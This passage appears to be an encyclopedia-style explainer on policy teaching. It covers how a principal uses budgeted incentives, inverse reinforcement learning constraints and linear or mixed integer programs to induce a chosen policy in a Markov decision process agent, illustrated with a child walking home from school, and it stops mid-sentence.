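# Policy teaching: inducing a desired policy through incentives and environment design

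## The problem: influencing an agent that cannot be commanded

Policy teaching is the problem of getting an agent to follow a particular plan of behaviour when nobody can order it to. A principal, who cares what the agent does, can attach rewards to parts of the agent's world or change that world in limited ways. The agent then does whatever is best by its own standards. Haoqi Zhang, David Parkes and Yiling Chen, computer scientists at Harvard, studied the problem in papers from 2008 and 2009, where they call the principal the "interested party". Their examples include a teacher who gives gold stars for homework, a firm that discounts its products, and parents who offer television time to a child who comes home after school.

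Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, model the agent with a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice, and let the principal influence its decisions through limited incentives. A reward in one state changes the value of every sequence of actions that leads there, so the principal has to consider the agent's whole plan even when it cares about a single action. The original problem involves two parties who want different things, neither of them an attacker, though security researchers later applied much the same mathematics to attacks on learning systems.

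### How the agent decides

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function P and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent collects the reward R(s) for its current state s and takes an action a. The world then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). The process continues forever, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state, including states that the agent may never reach.

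The value function measures how well a policy does. It gives the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The Q function gives the worth of taking some action a now, whatever π recommends, and following π from the next step on:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V^π(s′)

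A policy is optimal exactly when the action it names in each state has the highest Q value available there. If another action had a higher Q value in some state, the agent could switch to it whenever it reached that state, gain something on every visit and lose nothing elsewhere, so the policy would not be optimal. Conversely, if no single departure from the policy brings a gain, no series of departures does either. After the last departure in a finite series, the agent is back on the policy, so that departure is a single one and the agent loses nothing by dropping it. The same reasoning then removes the one before it, and so on back to the start. Infinite series bring no gain either, because discounting makes everything far enough in the future count for almost nothing.

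A policy is therefore optimal exactly when a set of inequalities holds, one for each state and each alternative action. A principal that wants the agent to follow a certain policy has to make all of them true.

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, tested their methods on a simulated child who walks home from school across a four-by-four grid with a park on it. The example here reduces the grid to three states: School, Park and Home. The child starts at School and can go to Park or Home. At Park, it can stay or go Home. Home is absorbing, so no action leads out of it. Every move succeeds. The child's reward is 0 at School, 2 for each step at Park and 1 for each step at Home, and the discount factor is 0.5.

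A child who stays at the park for good collects 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, which comes to 4. A child who is at home collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 2. Seen from School, one step earlier, those prospects are worth half as much: 2 for going to the park and staying, 1 for going straight home. A visit to the park followed by home lies in between, at 1.5. The Q values for the policy "go to the park and stay" confirm that the child has no reason to change any part of it:

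| State | Action | Q value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School | go to Park | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| School | go Home | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Park | stay | 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 |
| Park | go Home | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 |

So the child goes to the park and stays there. The parents would rather have it at home.

### What the principal may offer

The principal influences the agent through an incentive function Δ, which adds a reward Δ(s) to each state, so the agent plans with R + Δ instead of R. Rewards can also attach to pairs of a state and an action, which gives the principal finer control. The target policy is the one the principal wants the agent to follow. The principal also has its own reward function, G, and a value function, V_G, which measures the value of the agent's policy to the principal. These matter when the principal has no fixed target and wants the most valuable behaviour it can get.

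Without limits on Δ the problem would be trivial, since a large enough bribe moves anyone in this model. Zhang and Parkes therefore call an incentive function admissible with respect to a target policy π only if it satisfies three conditions:

- V_Δ(s) = Δ(s) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V_Δ(s′) for every state s. This defines V_Δ, the expected discounted sum of payments to an agent that follows π.
- V_Δ(start) ≤ Dmax. The expected spending, counted from the start state, stays within a budget.
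- 0 ≤ Δ(s) ≤ Δmax for every state s. The principal may not punish, and no single payment may exceed a cap.

Suppose the parents promise the child a treat worth 0.4 for each step at home. If the child goes straight home, the treats total 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + …, or 0.4, after discounting. The promise is admissible with a budget of 0.5, but it fails because going straight home is now worth 1.4 to the child and the park is still worth 2. The child stays at the park and the parents give out no treats. The budget condition counts what the parents would give if the child followed the target policy, so an offer can be within budget and still not change the child's behavior. A policy is teachable when some admissible offer makes it optimal for the agent.

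The principal has to pay for the behaviour it wants because it cannot punish. If the parents could fine the child 2 for each step at the park, the park itself would be worth nothing to the child. The child's best plan would then be to go straight home, so the parents would get what they want without collecting a fine or paying anything. A principal who could make credible threats would hardly need a budget. Economists call this restriction limited liability. *The Design of Optimal Dependency and Rewards* (2025), an economic model of how to reward repeated performance, uses it to mean that the principal cannot penalize an agent for failing to perform.

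That model, like the founding version of policy teaching, gives the principal no benefit from money left in the budget, as when an office must return unspent funds to the government at the end of the year. Zhang and Parkes have the principal maximize V_G subject to the budget, though they note that one can subtract the payments from G instead. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) does subtract them. The principal chooses a non-negative transfer for each action at each step, which is added to the agent's reward and subtracted from the principal's. The paper's example is an insurer that offers discounts to a client. Which version fits depends on whether the principal can use the money for something else. Parents with a fixed allowance of television time are closer to the budget version, and a firm that grants rebates is closer to the version that subtracts payments.

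### The founding assumptions

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, set down what they take for granted:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. The agent's reward stays within a known bound, Rmax, in absolute value.
3. The agent is a planner: it can compute an optimal policy.
4. The principal observes the agent's policy.
5. Payments add to reward, so that an agent with an offer Δ plans with R + Δ.
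6. The agent's own reward function persists from one interaction to the next.
7. The agent is myopic: it does not consider how its behaviour now will affect the offers it gets later.

Of these, the planning assumption matters most, and Zhang and Parkes call it fundamental. They require the agent to behave, in the long run, as an optimal planner would in the changed environment. It does not have to understand its own preferences or adjust as soon as an offer appears.

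The word "myopic" in the seventh assumption is slightly misleading, because the agent looks ahead without limit within a given environment. The child weighs every future step at the park against every future step at home, but does not consider that a long stay at the park today might bring a better offer tomorrow.

Observing an agent's policy requires more than observing its behaviour, because a policy covers every state and the agent may not visit them all. For example, a child who always goes straight home never shows what they would do at the park. When the principal sees only the agent's paths through the states, Zhang and Parkes suggest using samples of those paths to approximate the reward function. Zhang, Parkes and Chen extended the method to partial observations in a 2009 paper.

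The fifth assumption is more restrictive than it looks. It requires that payment and enjoyment be measured on the same scale, and that an offer change only what the child earns by going elsewhere, not how much the child likes the park.

Zhang and Parkes admit that the assumptions of planning, persistence and myopia are hard to satisfy. They expect no major trouble from mild violations, such as an agent that can almost plan or a reward that stays almost constant. They show that a simple rule can still teach a forward-looking agent the target policy if the agent is patient enough and the policy is teachable. For planning and persistence, they give no theorem or test, and their expectation holds only when the agent's options differ clearly in value. If the offer makes home only slightly better than the park, a small error in the child's planning is enough to send it to the park. The principal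 can guard against such errors by making the preferred action better by a wider margin, which requires larger incentives.

### Promises that need not be paid

The nearest forerunner from game theory is *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), first presented at a conference in 2003. It considers an interested party who faces several players in a game that the party did not design. The interested party cannot change the rules, forbid any strategy or make the players pay. It can only promise them non-negative payments that depend on what everyone does, and the players believe these promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume little about the players' rationality, only that they avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another strategy does at least as well whatever the other players do, and strictly better in at least one case.

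In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The interested party wants them to choose different providers. It promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast, and to pay agent 2 10 if both choose slow. Agent 1 now does better with fast whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and agent 2 does better with slow whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). Agent 1 therefore chooses fast and agent 2 chooses slow, so neither condition is met and the interested party pays nothing.

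The name k-implementation refers to the amount k that the interested party must actually hand over in the worst case. For a single desired combination of strategies z, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible amount is

k(z) = Σᵢ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff, z₋ᵢ stands for the other players' part of z, and the maximum runs over player i's own strategies xᵢ. In words: take the most that each player could gain by deserting z while the others keep to it, and add up those gains. The sum is zero exactly when nobody could gain, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, so equilibria are the outcomes that cost nothing. Getting both agents onto the fast provider would cost 2, because each could gain 1 by leaving. Getting both onto the slow one would cost 8. When the interested party has a whole set of acceptable outcomes in mind, deciding whether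 a given k suffices is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

The promise to agent 1 is free because the bonus depends on a choice by agent 2 that agent 2 then has no reason to make. With a lone agent, there is no other player's choice for a bonus to depend on, and a payment in a state that the target policy never visits can only make deviating from that policy more attractive. For the child, the formula's sum reduces to one term, the gap in value between the best plan and the desired one. Going home is worth 1 and the park 2, so the parents must be ready to spend at least 1, and a little more to break the tie. Policy teaching with one agent therefore requires actual spending, which makes the budget a substantial part of the problem.

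### Reports, contracts and watched behaviour

Mechanism design, the part of economics that deals with auctions and voting rules, also concerns people whose preferences the designer does not know. The agents report something about their preferences, and a centre uses the reports to choose the outcome, as when an auctioneer collects bids and then allocates the goods. Zhang, Chen and Parkes point out two differences in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. In their problem, the principal infers preferences from repeated observation instead of reports, and the agent takes the final action. Parents using mechanism design would ask the child how much it likes the park and then decide where it spends the afternoon, whereas in policy teaching the child chooses where to go and the parents learn its preferences from those choices.

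Zhang and Parkes give practical reasons for not simply asking the agent about its preferences. An agent may find it hard to put a number on a single state when the states are interrelated, and even harder to rank policies, most of which it has never considered. They also regard questioning as intrusive. A principal that cannot impose actions on the agent has little reason to think it can make the agent sit through a long interview.

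Principal-agent theory supplies the vocabulary and the general aim of aligning one party's interest with another's through pay. Its central difficulty is hidden action. The principal cannot see what the agent did and ties payment to outcomes instead. An employer, for example, sees the sales figures and must guess how hard the salesman worked. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020), by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, places this problem at the base of contract theory and separates it from problems of hidden information, which include mechanism design. *Auctions with Contract Design* (2026) traces the field to the classic models of Ross, Holmström, Grossman and Hart, and Mirrlees, which deal with hidden effort. Policy teaching mostly avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent's behavior can be observed, as when the parents can see where the child is.

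Zhang and Parkes address difficulties that k-implementation and principal-agent theory had mostly left alone. The agent makes a sequence of decisions, so a payment in one state changes the value of actions in others. The principal has a limited budget, whereas the party in k-implementation may promise any sum. The principal also may not know the agent's reward, whereas Monderer and Tennenholtz assume in their main results that the players' payoffs are known. Zhang and Parkes describe principal-agent theory as working largely in simpler environments with known preferences. That description fits its hidden-action models better than economics as a whole, where screening models have long dealt with unknown preferences. Policy teaching and principal-agent theory have also become less distinct since then. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) studies a principal and an agent who interact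 over many steps, each with information that the other lacks.

The principal usually doesn't know the agent's preferences, as Zhang and Parkes acknowledge. They still begin with a principal who knows the agent's reward exactly, because the inequalities that make a policy optimal are then linear in the payments, and a linear program can find the cheapest offer.

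## Paying for one chosen policy when the agent's reward is known

A principal that has chosen a target policy and knows the agent's reward function needs to work out which reward functions would make the target optimal for the agent. The agent's own reward function is usually not one of them, so the principal has to add payments that turn it into one, and it wants to spend as little as possible.

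The description comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximizing. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used inequalities to characterize all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They wanted to explain an agent's existing behaviour, while Zhang and Parkes apply the same inequalities to behaviour the principal wants.

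### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Write the rewards of all the states as one column of numbers, R, and their values under the target policy as another, V. Let Pπ be the table of transition probabilities under the target policy π, so that row s gives the chance of reaching each next state when the agent takes the action π(s). The definition of the value function then becomes a single equation:

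V = R + γPπV

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γPπ)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R

The inverse always exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted. The value of s is therefore the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its expected discounted visits.

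Now compare the target action with some other action a. Let Pa be the transition table for an agent that takes a in every state. The target is optimal when its action has at least as high a Q value as a in every state, which means, row by row,

R + γPπV ≥ R + γPaV

The agent collects the reward of its current state whichever action it takes, so R drops out of both sides. Dividing by γ leaves (Pπ − Pa)V ≥ 0, and putting in the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

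(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

These inequalities are the IRL constraints, one for each state and alternative action. Once the policy is fixed, everything to the left of R is constant, so each constraint is linear in the rewards.

For the child, let the target be to go home from both School and Park. Home is then worth 2R(Home), because the child collects R(Home) forever at a discount factor of 0.5. Park is worth R(Park) + R(Home). Going home beats going to the park, or staying there, when Home is worth at least as much as Park, and this simplifies to

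R(Home) ≥ R(Park)

School and Park give the same inequality because the child chooses between the same two destinations in both places. The child's own rewards, 1 at Home and 2 at Park, violate it.

The IRL constraints also hold if every reward is zero, because the agent's actions then make no difference. Many candidate rewards fit the same behaviour, which makes it hard for an observer to find the agent's true reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell favour simple candidates by adding a penalty that encourages rewards to be non-zero in only a few states. The principal can choose among the candidates by how much each would cost to reach.

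### The cheapest payment

The principal looks for the least expensive payments Δ that move the agent's reward into the set. Zhang and Parkes write this as a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimize and all the constraints are linear:

- Minimize V_Δ(start), the expected discounted payment to an agent that follows the target.
- Let R_T = R + Δ be the reward that the agent plans with.
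- Require γ(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R_T ≥ ε in every state, for every action a other than the target action.
- Require Δ to be admissible with respect to the target.

The margin ε is a small positive number. Without it, the principal could stop at payments that leave the agent indifferent, and an indifferent agent may do something else. Requiring only that the target be strictly better would leave no cheapest offer, because the parents could always promise a little less and still stay above the point of indifference. With the factor γ in front, ε measures a difference in Q values. Zhang and Parkes omit this factor in their workshop paper, which only changes the scale of ε.

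For the child, the whole program shrinks to a few terms. A child who starts at School and goes straight home visits School once, never visits Park, and makes 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 discounted visit to Home. The parents therefore minimize

Δ(School) + Δ(Home)

subject to 1 + Δ(Home) ≥ 2 + Δ(Park) + 2ε. The margin appears as 2ε because both destinations lie one step away, so a difference in their values counts for only half as much in the Q values. A payment at School costs money and changes nothing. A payment at Park costs nothing, because the child never goes there, but it raises the payment needed at Home. The cheapest offer is therefore Δ(Home) = 1 + 2ε and zero elsewhere, and its discounted cost from School is also 1 + 2ε.

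With ε = 0.1, the parents pay 1.2 for each step at Home. Home is then worth 4.4 and Park 4.2, and the Q values are:

| State | Action | Q value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School | go Home | 2.2 |
| School | go to Park | 2.1 |
| Park | go Home | 4.2 |
| Park | stay | 4.1 |

In both states, the target action's Q value is exactly 0.1 higher than that of the next best action. If the child misjudges each Q value by less than 0.05, it still chooses to go home.

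Errors in the principal's knowledge of R are more dangerous, because an error in one state's reward counts every time the agent visits that state. The target policy is guaranteed to remain optimal if the principal has misjudged each state's reward by less than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). This bound is 0.05 for the child, but only about 0.0005 for an agent with the same margin and a discount factor of 0.99.

A budget of 1.1 would be too small for this offer. With that budget, the program would have no solution for ε = 0.1 but would have one for ε = 0.05. If the program has no solution, no admissible payment induces the target with that margin, but one may still induce it with a smaller margin.

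The problem is linear because the target policy is fixed. The cost of an offer is the expected number of visits to each state times the payment there, summed over all states. A fixed target determines the expected visits, so only the payments are unknown. If the principal also had to choose the policy, both would be unknown and the cost would contain their products. The principal also would not know which inequalities to impose, since they depend on which action the agent should prefer in each state. Zhang and Parkes prove that the problem without a fixed target is NP-hard. With a fixed target, the number of inequalities grows only with the number of states times the number of actions, and standard methods solve such linear programs efficiently.

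### The least a principal can pay

The parents pay a little over 1, which matches the minimum that Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives for the child. No scheme of non-negative payments can reduce the discounted cost below what the child gives up.

To see why, let V* be the value of the agent's best plan before any payments, counted from the start state, and let V^π be the value of the target by the agent's own reward. After the offer, the target is worth V^π plus the payments that come with it, V_Δ. The agent's old plan is still available and still worth at least V*, because payments cannot be negative. If the agent is to choose the target, then

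V^π + V_Δ ≥ V*, so V_Δ ≥ V* − V^π

The right-hand side is the agent's opportunity cost. The bound holds only without fines, which could make the old plan worth less than V*.

State payments sometimes cost more than this minimum because they can also reward the behaviour the principal wants to prevent. Suppose the park closes after one step, so a child who goes there must go home next. Going to the park is now worth 1.5 and going straight home is worth 1, so the child gives up 0.5 by going straight home. But a child who visits the park first also receives any payment x at Home, one step later. Going straight home is therefore worth 1 + x, and going by way of the park is worth 1.5 + 0.5x. The parents have to offer x = 1, twice the opportunity cost, just to make the child indifferent. If they could pay for the act of going home directly from School, 0.5 would be enough.

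### What payments to states cannot do

State payments cannot induce some policies, however large the payments are. Suppose the parents would be happy for the child to play at the park for one step and then go home. At School, the child will choose Park over Home only if Park has the higher value. But at Park, it will choose going home over staying only if Home has the higher value, which contradicts the first condition.

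Punishments or a larger budget would not help, because the reward of the current state does not affect the comparison between actions. The child's choice depends only on where each action leads, and School and Park lead to the same two places. A treat worth 1 for each step at Home would make Park and Home equally valuable, so the child would be willing to go to the park first and home afterwards, but equally willing to follow any other plan. Zhang and Parkes give a smaller example with two states and the actions "stay" and "move". An agent that stays wherever it is must value both states equally, so it never strictly prefers to stay.

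The obstacle disappears if the principal can pay for a particular action in a particular state. The parents can offer a payment b for leaving the park. Going home from Park is then worth 3 + b, and staying one more step before going home is worth 3.5 + 0.5b. Going home immediately is better by ε when b = 1 + 2ε. At School, the child still prefers the park. The payment arrives one step after School, so its discounted cost is 0.5 + ε, just above the 0.5 that the child gives up by leaving early (2 − 1.5).

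Zhang and Parkes observe that state-action rewards can strictly support any policy, for example by giving the same positive reward to every action that follows the policy and nothing to the others. If the agent has its own preferences, the principal can calculate cheaper payments. In each state, it pays the agent what the agent would lose by taking the target action once and then returning to its best plan. Every target action is then exactly as good as the best alternative, and the agent's total value is V*, as it was before the offer. The cost is therefore V* − V^π, the least possible. Adding ε for every step on the target makes each target action better by ε and raises the cost by at most ε/(1 − γ). For the target of going straight home, the total cost is 1 + 2ε, the same as the cheapest state payment.

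State-action payments can therefore induce any policy if the budget and the cap on single payments are large enough. But the principal must be able to see and reward individual actions. Parents can easily tell whether the child is at home, but to reward the child for leaving the park, someone has to see the child leave.

### Targets that leave some choices open

The parents may care only that the child goes home from School, not what it would do at the park. Zhang and colleagues extend their methods to such partial target policies, which specify an action in some states and leave the others to the agent. The principal still has to consider the unspecified states, because the child's choice at School depends on how much reward it expects from going to the park, and that depends on what it would do there.

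The problem remains linear if the named actions never lead the agent into an open state. The principal can then treat the value of each open state as another unknown and require it to be at least the value the agent could get from any action there. Overstating this value would only make deviating from the target more attractive and the constraints harder to satisfy, so the program still finds the true minimum cost.

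This method fails if the target passes through open states, because an overstated value would then make the target look better than it is. The principal could solve a separate linear program for every way of filling in the open choices, but even ten open states with three actions each would require 59,049 programs. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) note more generally in *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents* that inducing any one of a set of policies can be computationally harder than inducing a single given policy.

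Leaving a choice open can save money. If the parents can pay for actions, getting the child to go home from School costs 1 + ε when they don't care what it would do at Park, and 1 + 2ε when they also want it to go home from there. In the second case, they must promise a payment for leaving Park. The child never collects this payment, but the promise makes Park slightly more attractive from School, so the parents must pay more for going home from School.

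### One offer for several agents

Often the principal cannot make a separate offer to each agent. A web developer who wants visitors to view certain pages in order has one website for all of them, even though their interests differ. Dufton and Larson (2009), in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, study a principal who must choose a single Δ for all agents. The agents do not interact. They have the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor, but each has its own reward function, which the principal knows.

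Suppose the child has a younger sister who likes the park even more, with a reward of 3 there and 1 at home. The parents have to pay 1 + 2ε at Home to bring the first child there and 2 + 2ε to bring the sister. If they must offer both the same amount, it has to be 2 + 2ε, and the first child gets 1 more than necessary.

The same thing happens in larger problems. For a given state and alternative action, every agent's constraint multiplies the payments by the same numbers, and only the required total differs. Dufton and Larson keep only the highest requirement, so the linear program for a thousand agents is no larger than for one. The program has a solution exactly when some admissible offer teaches the target to all the agents with the required margin.

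In this model, differences between the agents' rewards do not by themselves prevent the principal from inducing a common policy. If some set of state rewards makes the target policy strictly optimal, the principal can scale those rewards up until they outweigh every difference between the agents. It can then remove any negative payments by adding the same amount to every state, which changes no agent's choices. (Potential-based shaping, discussed later with learning agents, is a larger family of payments that leave choices unchanged.) If the program has no solution even for a very small margin, either the spending limits are too tight or state payments cannot strictly induce the target policy in any of the agents.

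Differences in patience are a more serious problem because they can rule out a common scheme of bonuses. Gan and colleagues study a principal who pays for actions. They prove that a common scheme always exists if the agents' discount factors are equal, and they give an example in which none exists for two agents with identical rewards but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5.

In the example, the target action in one state keeps the agent there and earns a bonus x at every step. The target action in another state ends the process and earns a single bonus y. In either state, the agent can instead earn 1 immediately and move to the other. The patient agent values the stream of bonuses at 10x, so it will take the single bonus only if y is more than 1 + 9x. The impatient agent values the stream at 2x, so it will stay for the stream only if y is less than 4x − 2. No non-negative x satisfies both conditions.

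When the principal cannot tell the agents apart, an agent could pose as the other to get a better offer, so each must like its own offer at least as much as the other's. Separate offers do not solve the problem under this requirement. A large enough penalty on every action outside the target solves it for all agents at once, and agents that follow the target never incur the penalty.

If the budget is too small to teach everyone, the principal can look for the largest group it can teach with one offer. Dufton and Larson propose testing groups from largest to smallest until one group's linear program has a solution. With twenty agents, there are about a million possible groups.

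They also consider a principal who would settle for behaviour that resembles the target. Each agent gets a score of 1 for a perfect match and less for greater differences, and the principal maximizes either the sum of the scores or the lowest score. Dufton and Larson define the score in two ways:

- The short-term score compares where the agent's policy and the target lead from each state in a single step.
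- The long-term score compares where the agent ends up after many steps.

They also describe a medium-term version, based on the paths an agent takes, but find it harder to define formally.

The long-term and short-term scores can differ widely. If the target is to go straight home, a child who visits the park first and then goes home gets a perfect long-term score, because it ends up at home for good. Its short-term score is only about 0.14, because its first move is wrong. Whether the parents maximize the sum of the scores or the minimum can also change what they offer. Suppose they can offer at most 1.5 per child, enough to bring home the first child but not the sister. On the long-term measure, a child who stays at the park scores about 0.14. Bringing the first child home raises the sum from 0.27 to 1.14 but leaves the minimum at 0.14, so parents who maximize the minimum would gain nothing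 by making the offer.

Maximizing similarity is no longer a linear problem, because the principal has to determine what each agent will do. Dufton and Larson use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. They tested it on grids where each agent had one randomly chosen favourite square and the target was to reach the centre. The search came within 0.01 per cent of the best possible score, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. But in these tests the best possible score required every agent to follow the target exactly, a case their linear program already solves. The tests therefore give little evidence of how well the search works when no single offer can teach every agent.

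## Choosing the best policy a budget can buy

The parents may not have a single target in mind. They would most like the child to come straight home, but they prefer a short stop at the park to a whole afternoon there, and they don't know in advance which of these their treats can bring about. Zhang and Parkes call this problem value-based policy teaching. The principal looks for the teachable policy with the highest V_G and payments that induce it.

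Suppose the parents' reward is 0 for each step the child spends at School, −1 at Park and 2 at Home. A child who is home for good is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4, to them, and half as much seen from School. The child has four possible policies. If the parents can pay for actions, they face these prices:

| From School | From Park | Worth to the parents | Lowest cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| go to Park | stay | −1 | 0 |
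| go to Park | go Home | 0.5 | 0.5 + ε |
| go Home | stay | 2 | 1 + ε |
| go Home | go Home | 2 | 1 + 2ε |

A budget of 0.75 is too small for the parents to bring the child straight home. The best they can do is promise a treat for leaving the park. The child then stops at the park for one step and goes home, which is worth 0.5 to the parents instead of −1. Raising the budget to 0.9 would not improve this, but a budget a little above 1 would bring the child straight home and raise the value to 2.

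These jumps make the best offer difficult to compute. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a bonus of 1 gets the agent to adopt the desired policy and any smaller bonus has no effect. A method that improves an offer in small steps may therefore have no indication of which way to change it.

If the parents can pay only for states, a budget of 0.75 can't change the child's behaviour with any positive margin. A treat of 1 for each step at Home would make the child indifferent between all its plans. The treats would cost 0.5 if the child stopped at the park before going home, which is within the budget, but 1 if it went straight home. Without a required margin, the offer is admissible when the intended policy is "park first, then home", even though the child might go straight home and exceed the budget. A margin therefore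 also protects the principal from overspending on an unintended policy.

### Packing a knapsack

Comparing four policies one by one is easy, but with 20 states and five actions there are 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion. Zhang and Parkes prove that the value-based problem is NP-hard, even when the principal knows the agent's reward, by showing that it contains the knapsack problem. In that problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the goal is to choose the items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit.

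Zhang and Parkes's construction has a start state, an end state and two states for each item, one for taking it and one for leaving it. The agent decides on each item in order. Taking item i reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight cᵢ and gives the principal its value vᵢ, while leaving it gives neither anything. The agent reaches item i after i steps, so discounting would multiply both amounts by γⁱ. The construction multiplies them by γ⁻ⁱ to cancel this.

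Without payments, the agent takes nothing. To make it take item i, the principal must compensate it for the item's weight, which costs cᵢ counted from the start. The principal's spending therefore equals the total weight of the items taken, and V_G equals their total value. If the budget equals the weight limit, the best teachable policy takes the items that solve the knapsack problem. A fast method for every value-based problem would thus also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

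Suppose a child can do three chores, which take 3, 2 and 2 units of effort and are worth 5, 3 and 3 to the parents. The parents must pay the child one unit per unit of effort, and they have a budget of 4. The largest chore gives the most value per unit of payment, but paying for it leaves only 1, which isn't enough for another chore. The two smaller chores use the whole budget and are worth 6 together. The parents therefore can't rely on choosing the chores with the most value per unit of payment first. In most MDPs the choices also affect one another. For example, a treat for leaving the park matters only if the child goes there.

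### A program with yes-or-no variables

When the target policy is fixed, the principal knows which inequalities to impose and can solve a linear program. Zhang and Parkes keep the inequalities linear but let the program also choose the policy. For each state s and action a, they add a variable X_sa that is 1 if the induced policy takes a in s and 0 otherwise, with exactly one action in each state getting a 1. The result is a mixed integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and the others can take any value.

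The program keeps track of three value functions:

- V is the agent's value, computed from its own reward plus the payments.
- V_G is the principal's value, computed from G.
- V_Δ is the expected discounted spending, computed from the payments alone.

All three have to follow the same policy. In each state, V_G(s) should equal Q_G(s, a) for the action that the agent takes, where Q_G is the principal's Q function. The obvious formula multiplies each Q value by X_sa and adds up the results, but this multiplies two unknowns and is no longer linear. Zhang and Parkes replace it with a pair of inequalities for every action:

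V_G(s) ≥ Q_G(s, a) − M(1 − X_sa)

V_G(s) ≤ Q_G(s, a) + M(1 − X_sa)

Here M is a large constant, and this technique is called the big-M method. For the chosen action, X_sa is 1, so the last term is zero and the two inequalities force V_G(s) to equal Q_G(s, a). For every other action, the last term is so large that the inequalities have no effect.

The same device makes V_Δ and V follow the policy. The agent's value must also satisfy V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action, so the chosen action must be the agent's best. The program imposes no such condition on V_G, because the agent doesn't choose actions for the principal's benefit. The program maximizes V_G at the start state, subject to the budget and the cap on single payments.

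For the child, with action payments, a margin of 0.1 and a budget of 0.75, the solution is:

| State | Chosen action | V | V_G | V_Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School | go to Park | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Park | go Home | 4.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Home | none | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The only payment is 1.2 for leaving the park. Any policy that starts with going home would raise the spending at School to at least 1.1.

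The margin in this program is optional, but leaving it out means assuming that an indifferent agent chooses what the principal prefers. Ben-Porat and colleagues make the same assumption, though they show that a tiny extra bonus makes it unnecessary when the process has no cycles. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also starts by assuming favourable ties, in a problem where a defender places a limited amount of reward to lure an attacker into chosen states. The assumption is harder to justify there, since an attacker has no reason to break ties in the defender's favour.

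The constant M must be at least as large as any possible gap between two values. Zhang and Parkes use the difference between earning the highest possible reward forever and earning the lowest. The parents' rewards run from −1 to 2, so with a discount factor of 0.5 this difference is 3/(1 − 0.5), or 6. With a discount factor of 0.99 it would be 300.

Large constants slow the search. A solver usually starts by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which gives it an optimistic estimate of what is possible. If M is 300, even an X of 0.99 allows V_G(s) to be wrong by 3, so the estimate isn't very useful. Zhang and Parkes therefore keep the constants as small as they can.

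They measured solve times on random versions of the walk home from school, in which the child could move in four directions or stay put. In one set of grids, every road square had the same reward. In a second set, the rewards varied along the road, and in a third, every square had a random reward. In the first two sets, the child's reward was between 0.5 and 1.5 at the park and between 1 and 2 at home, while the parents' reward was between −1.5 and −0.5 at the park and between 2 and 4 at home. The budget was usually large enough to get the child to go home after stopping at the park, but rarely large enough to get the child to walk straight home.

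On a desktop computer of the time, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds to solve and those with 20 took 4 to 7 minutes, averaged over ten instances. The time roughly doubled with each added state. At that rate, 30 states would have taken three to five days. Computers and solvers are much faster now, but if the doubling continues, a thousandfold speed-up makes it possible to solve problems with only about ten more states in the same time. The same experiments also tested how a principal can learn the child's reward. Zhang and Parkes expect tighter bounds on the unknown reward to shorten solve times in that case.

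### Counting payments as a cost

Suppose the parents cared much less about where the child was, with a reward of −0.2 at Park and 0.2 at Home. With a budget of 1.25, they would still spend a little over 1 to bring the child straight home, even though this would raise their value by only 0.4. If they have another use for the money, they should maximize V_G − V_Δ instead. Both terms are already in the mixed integer program, so only the objective changes.

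The budgeted problem remains hard when payments are subtracted from the principal's reward. Zhang and Parkes repeat the knapsack construction, but raise the principal's reward for each item by the item's weight. After paying the agent, the principal keeps exactly the item's value, so it still has to solve the knapsack problem.

They left open how hard the problem is when the principal subtracts payments but has no spending limit. If it can pay for actions, the opportunity-cost bound gives an answer. The cheapest way to induce a policy π costs V* − V^π, apart from a small amount for the margin, so the principal is left with

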